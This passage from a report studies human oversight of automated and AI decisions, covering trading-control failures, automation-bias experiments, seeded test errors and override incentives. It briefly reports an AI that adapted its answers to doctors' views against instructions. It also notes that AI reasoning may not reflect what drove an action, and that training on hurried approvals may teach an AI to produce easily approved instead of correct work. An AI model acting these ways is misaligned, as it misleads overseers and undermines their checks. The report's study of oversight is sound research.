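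The SEC does not report that anyone wanted to disconnect the system but was afraid to. This is weak evidence that nobody was afraid, because the SEC was investigating the firm's controls, not its employees' motives. Fear could still have played a part. The system handled about 1% or more of all trading in American listed shares, so a technician who disconnected it would have interrupted service to many customers and, without a rule to point to, would have had to defend the decision personally.

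### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup's London trading business, software flagged a mistake made by a trader. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

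The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the size of the order. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by their price, but the price data was unavailable and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they cancelled part of the order. The rest were soft warnings. The trader could either dismiss them all with one click or cancel the whole order, and dismissed them without reading the full list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion.

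The FCA's figures show what happened to the order after that mistake.

| What happened | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before they left the first system | $248 billion |
| The second system rejected orders on arrival | $7 billion |
| The second system suspended orders after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |

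Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value. The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader was wrong to override the soft warnings, but did so without weighing them. The trader thought the order was the right size and apparently treated the pop-up as a routine obstacle, much as doctors treat many drug alerts. The FCA criticised the pop-up's design, which let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings without reading them.

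The staff who should have caught the mistake also missed it. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and a desk that usually dealt with outside clients was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were busy calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed it up four hours later.

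The Citigroup trader noticed at 9:07 that the firm's positions were wrong, found the error and cancelled the order by 9:10, after several attempts. The trader does not seem to have been unwilling to step in, even though doing so exposed the trader's own mistake. But this is a poor test of whether fear of blame deters overrides, because the order was clearly wrong. Neither the Citigroup case nor the Knight case shows what a trader does when an algorithm is only probably wrong.

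### Limits that need no one's judgment

Regulators have responded to such accidents mainly by requiring firms to limit what their systems can do. *Constructing Envelopes*, by Marti, Lawrence and Steele, describes how American regulators and others built boundaries around high-speed trading between 2009 and 2016 without changing the algorithms themselves. This approach works even if nobody fully understands an algorithm, because a limit on the size of an order, for example, applies whether or not the forecast behind the order is right.

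Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The European Union's main law on financial markets, which took effect in 2018, also requires trading limits and proper monitoring. Min and Borch point out that the law leaves firms to decide what counts as suitable, so a firm could comply on paper without making the market much safer.

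The hard blocks on Citigroup's order worked even though the trader had not noticed the mistake, whereas the soft warnings depended on the trader's attention. A hard block also spares staff from having to justify stopping a trade. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a group of orders since 2013, but the London desk had none until 11 days after the accident. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. It fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

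Kill switches are different because somebody usually has to decide to press them. EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Staff can therefore stop an algorithm, but they may still hesitate if they expect to be punished for stopping it unnecessarily. A firm can reduce this reluctance by specifying in advance when to press the switch, as Tyler Capital's procedure partly did.

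Hard limits still depend on human judgment, which people exercise earlier and under less pressure but can still get wrong. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each share, which the FCA considered far too high. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The people who set limits may have their own reasons to avoid being strict, because traders will complain when a tight limit blocks some legitimate trades, while a loose one causes no trouble until there is an accident.

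Staff can also switch protections off by mistake. Beunza and colleagues interviewed someone who ran a trading venue and had phoned its members about a data problem. One member replied that someone at the firm had accidentally turned off one of its automatic protections in all of its markets.

Exchanges provide another safeguard by halting trading for everyone. Under one American rule, trading in a share pauses if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, and other rules halt the whole market. Traders therefore don't have to decide whether prices have become unreasonable, and their firms don't lose business to competitors that keep trading.

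Halting everyone at once matters because a firm that stops trading to protect itself can harm the market. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour before largely recovering. The New York Stock Exchange's public price data was late, by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Many firms' systems detected that this data did not match the prices they received directly, and stopped trading as a precaution. This left fewer buyers, which may have made prices fall further. The official report concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role, but later researchers have argued that the data problem was a critical part of the crash.

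Prices recovered after the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Earlier halts on the New York Stock Exchange had not stopped the fall, so a halt is not always enough. Exchanges reward firms called market makers for standing ready to buy and sell. Min and Borch suggest that regulators consider stronger obligations for these firms to keep trading in turbulent periods. They accept that such rules would still have to let a firm press its kill switch when it can no longer supervise its system.

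## Tests of measures that keep a veto real

An exchange can halt trading automatically, but a hospital or a benefits office usually needs a person to judge each case. To keep that person's veto effective, an organisation can change how overseers form an opinion, test whether they catch errors, treat wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding a recommendation alike, or give each overseer fewer decisions. These measures address different reasons for accepting a wrong recommendation, so one that improves attention may not help an overseer who is afraid to override the AI.

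### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can ask overseers to record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, then let them revise it. The aim is to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The order may also affect blame, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before consulting the AI. Recording both decisions also shows when an overseer first disagreed with the AI and then adopted its answer, which an ordinary override rate does not show.

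Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers afterward, and they spent no longer on each case. But they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so answering first made them less accurate. The loss was small because those who saw the AI's answers from the start also copied its mistakes.

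People who form their own opinion before seeing an AI's assessment sometimes abandon it afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether fictional defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. At the same step, 34% of those who had seen the assessment first were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment outright, while another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

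In medicine, whether doctors consult the AI first or second has made little overall difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, compared with 75% without it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored about nine points higher when they consulted it first. The researchers also saw signs that the AI adapted its analysis to the doctor's answer, although they had instructed it not to. If so, the AI's second opinion may partly repeat the doctor's own.

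Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI gradually breaks down. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In those last ten, physicians who had recorded their own answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first.

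The physicians who answered first were more accurate before seeing the AI's advice than after, so some of them abandoned correct answers. Their unaided accuracy did not fall as the AI got worse, but their confidence did, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Deferring to the AI made sense given what the researchers had told them. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. But these physicians lacked accurate information about how the AI was currently performing, and only six of the 48 reported, without prompting, that it had become less reliable.

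A less worrying result comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which clinicians rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* concludes that having people decide before they see an AI's recommendation can improve how much they rely on the AI without helping them tell which recommendations to follow.

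### Prompts that force people to think

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an AI's recommendation, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In the best-known early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

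| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing methods | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No suggestion to follow | 49% |

The forcing methods therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, they made no clear difference (57% compared with 56%). Participants also found the system more complex with these methods. The benefit was clear among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but among the others it was small enough to be due to chance.

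Later tests suggest that the wording of a prompt matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although people thought it more helpful. Combining the two prompts may have been worse than using one. An employer who chooses the prompt that staff prefer could therefore choose a less effective one.

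In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing methods tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a medical trial without AI, also found no benefit, though the researchers were unsure whether participants had engaged with the tool.

Prompts also take time. A 30-second pause before each of 200 decisions uses 100 minutes of a working day. And prompts don't change the consequences of an override, so a reviewer who fears a manager's reaction may think carefully, conclude that the AI is probably wrong, and still accept its recommendation.

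### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, an overseer can look for flaws in them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and seven points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

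Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at telling when the model was wrong, but their figures only partly support this. The ranges in the table reflect whether the model's explanation was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
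| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning accepted wrong advice far less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages them from considering others. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis. They did better than that group because they accepted correct diagnoses more often and because their model was right in 80% of cases instead of 75%, though some advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for that difference. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%), so they do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. The 30% figure comes from only four cases, which 23 radiologists read.

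Explanations have helped less in other experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and by about nine when its predictions came with explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the model by Holstein and colleagues, in which people accept an answer when working alone takes too much effort. An explanation that points to one line in a patient's record makes checking easy, but three paragraphs of plausible argument may make it harder.

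Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an AI's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action. An overseer could then read the explanation for a wrong recommendation and find no fault in it.

Giving overseers an AI's prediction without a recommendation may work better than giving them more explanation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people responded to calls about mental-health crises. They chose between sending medical help and sending the police, with advice from an AI that was sometimes biased. MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that an explicit instruction from the biased system strongly influenced participants, but that they kept to their original, unbiased decisions when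 the system only flagged a risk of violence. The flag was a prediction and the instruction was a recommendation, so this is evidence for giving overseers predictions alone, at least where the AI's bias is a serious concern. If the AI is right and the overseer is biased, making the overseer less likely to follow the AI would do harm.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can check whether its own staff catch errors, which none of these measures shows, by placing seeded test cases in reviewers' normal work. Each case contains a recommendation known to be wrong. In airport security, for example, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Many of the laboratory experiments on automation bias also used planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but did not test, planting errors in the output of AI agents, which are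 systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. A reviewer who missed an error could then be given a break, a different task or retraining. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes the override rate on seeded errors as a research measure.

Suppose a benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations and a reviewer catches 30. The catch rate is 30/50, or 60%. Its approximate 95% margin of error is

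1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If a colleague catches 35 of 50, the office cannot conclude that the colleague is better, because a gap of ten points could easily be luck. Halving the margin would take 200 planted errors. The office would do better to pool the results of many reviewers to learn whether its veto works than to rank individuals on 50 cases each.

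The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. An office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and reviewers may find a swapped photograph more easily than a subtle miscalculation. If the AI makes 50 real errors in 5,000 cases, planting 50 more also roughly doubles how often reviewers see an error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the added errors may keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate could then be higher than the rate without tests.

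Reviewers can also pass by rejecting everything, so the office has to count overrides of correct recommendations too. It must withdraw each planted recommendation before anyone acts on it, which is easy for a written application but hard for an urgent scan.

Planted errors alone can't establish why a reviewer missed one. Recording the reviewer's first opinion as well would help. If the first answer was right and the final one follows the planted error, the reviewer did not overlook the problem. The cause could be self-doubt, as it may have been among Schlicker's physicians, or fear. To separate the two, the office could compare results from decisions that carry the reviewer's name with results from decisions that don't.

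Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. If employers discipline staff for missing tests, staff have a reason to override more often, but also to concentrate on spotting tests.

### Changing what an override costs

Reducing overseers' fear of blame requires a different kind of measure, one that changes what happens to them after a decision. The threshold model supports several such proposals, but its predictions are weaker evidence than a trial because they assume that staff notice the new rule and believe it.

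One proposal is to demand the same justification for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting it. The British Home Office's immigration tool asks caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation or put it on hold. If writing a reason costs the overseer c, and only overrides require one, the overseer will override when

q > (B_o + c) / (B_o + B_a)

where q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, B_o is the blame for a wrong override and B_a the blame for a wrong acceptance. If both kinds of blame are 1 and c is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If acceptances require the same effort, c cancels out and the threshold returns to 50%.

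Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides takes much more staff time, because acceptances are usually far more common. In an office that accepts 950 of 1,000 recommendations, one-minute explanations would take 50 minutes for the overrides alone and nearly 17 hours for all decisions. Staff would probably resort to stock phrases. The office could instead require reasons for a random sample of both, which would remove the unequal burden in less time, though neither version corrects unequal blame.

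Reviewing a sample of acceptances would do more to even out blame. Suppose managers examine every override but learn of only 5% of wrong acceptances, through complaints. Even if the penalty for each discovered mistake is the same, an overseer who cares only about penalties will not override until 95% sure that the AI is wrong. If managers also examine 25% of acceptances, that threshold falls to 80%, ignoring complaints. If they instead examine a random 10% of all decisions, it falls to 50%. In the office with 1,000 recommendations, this means 100 reviews instead of 50, but it also lets managers estimate how many acceptances are wrong, which they cannot do by reviewing only overrides.

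An employer can also promise not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith. This directly lowers B_o and therefore the threshold. But if overriding becomes completely safe while accepting does not, purely self-interested staff will override at the slightest doubt. A sensible rule would protect an override based on evidence the person recorded at the time, even if it turns out to be wrong, and would give the same protection to a reasoned acceptance. Legal shields that cover only doctors who follow an AI would push them toward accepting its recommendations. Staff also have to believe the promise, and disciplining even one nurse after a reasonable override could destroy that trust.

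A more selective approach gives the power to override only to people with a record of good overrides. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues gives some support for this, because a minority of judges seemed to improve on the algorithm. But a record takes a long time to build. If someone has been right in 30 of 50 overrides, their success rate has the same wide margin of error as that of the reviewer with 50 planted errors, and in many jobs nobody learns which overrides were right. New staff would have no record, but one who notices that a file contains the wrong person's photograph should still be able to stop the decision. The rule would therefore need an exception for clear evidence, or a quick way to refer the case to someone else.

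Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the person who approves an AI's output should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. Their paper does not test these proposals either. The 1% target reported at naviHealth is an extreme example of such a target. Dropping targets slows work, and a manager with a backlog will notice the delay before any benefit.

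### Time, and the number of decisions

A reviewer with too many cases may accept a doubtful recommendation because investigating it would delay all the others. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts making their final estimates gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure. This supports limiting caseloads, though the experiment did not test such a limit.

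A minimum review time is easier to enforce, since software can keep the "accept" button inactive for a while. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues tested a related measure, a 30-second wait, which worked about as well as their other forcing methods. But that wait came before the suggestion, when participants could use it to form their own view. If the wait came afterwards, people might just let the time pass without reviewing anything. A fixed minimum can also be too long. In Lijo's model, the best checking time shrinks as the AI improves, so a rule written for an early version of a system could waste time on a later one.

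A minimum review time is much harder to maintain with AI agents, because each one may ask for permission many times during a single task. If an employee supervises ten agents that each request 20 approvals an hour, they have 18 seconds for each request. With a two-minute minimum, the same work would need seven people. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to repeated requests. They argue that extended use of AI also erodes the skills that overseers need. If developers then treat hurried approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the AI may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

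They propose requesting approval only for actions that need human judgment, and grouping related actions so that a reviewer can assess the whole result. If only a tenth of the requests in the example needed approval, one person would have three minutes for each. Safety would then depend on whoever decides which actions can go ahead without approval, much as a trading firm's safety depends on whoever sets its limits. They also propose regular breaks and rotation between tasks.

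The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has suggested a similar division for medicine, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This would reduce clinicians' workload, but they would be unable to veto the AI when it was confident and wrong.

### Checking the system instead of each decision

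Green argues, more radically, that because individual oversight is weak, the institution rather than the person at the end of the process should be the main safeguard when governments use algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the task is suitable for one at all. It would also need evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

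Green would still allow human review and government algorithms, but agencies would have to show that their form of review works. An agency that promised to have caseworkers record their own view before seeing the algorithm's recommendation would have to show that this helps with the kind of decision it makes. The trial by Schlicker and colleagues would count against assuming that it does. Green would reject any algorithm that violated fundamental rights, however carefully someone reviewed its output.

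Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green's work, accept much of the criticism but keep the individual overseer as one layer among several. In their framework, a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for a decline in performance across many cases, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The declining heart-sound AI illustrates the difference between these layers. If an AI is right 96% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in ten cases is less than one in 2,000, so anyone who knew the correct answers would have had good reason to investigate after the second set of ten. Most of the physicians, who did not know the answers, did not notice the decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures.

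Institutional oversight can miss errors that a caseworker would catch. An agency that monitors average accuracy may be satisfied with a system that is right 99% of the time, but a caseworker can see that a particular file belongs to someone else. A public review can also become outdated, because AI systems can change every few months. Experiments on human oversight have produced conflicting results, so an agency could cite whichever ones suited it unless the reviewers insisted on a test with its own staff. These objections are reasons to keep a veto for specific evidence about a case, which Green's proposal allows, but they do not justify relying on the veto alone.

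A regulator could also phase out approval of individual decisions. For example, it might let an AI prescribe for one mild skin condition, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician would approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. Only the first stage gives the physician a full veto, because in the later stages the patient may already have the medicine by the time the physician finds a mistake.

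If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. That may be low enough for skin creams, but not for a drug that can kill. Both figures assume that the physicians would have noticed any errors. A physician who barely looked would also report none, so a few errors should be planted in the first stage to test whether physicians catch them.
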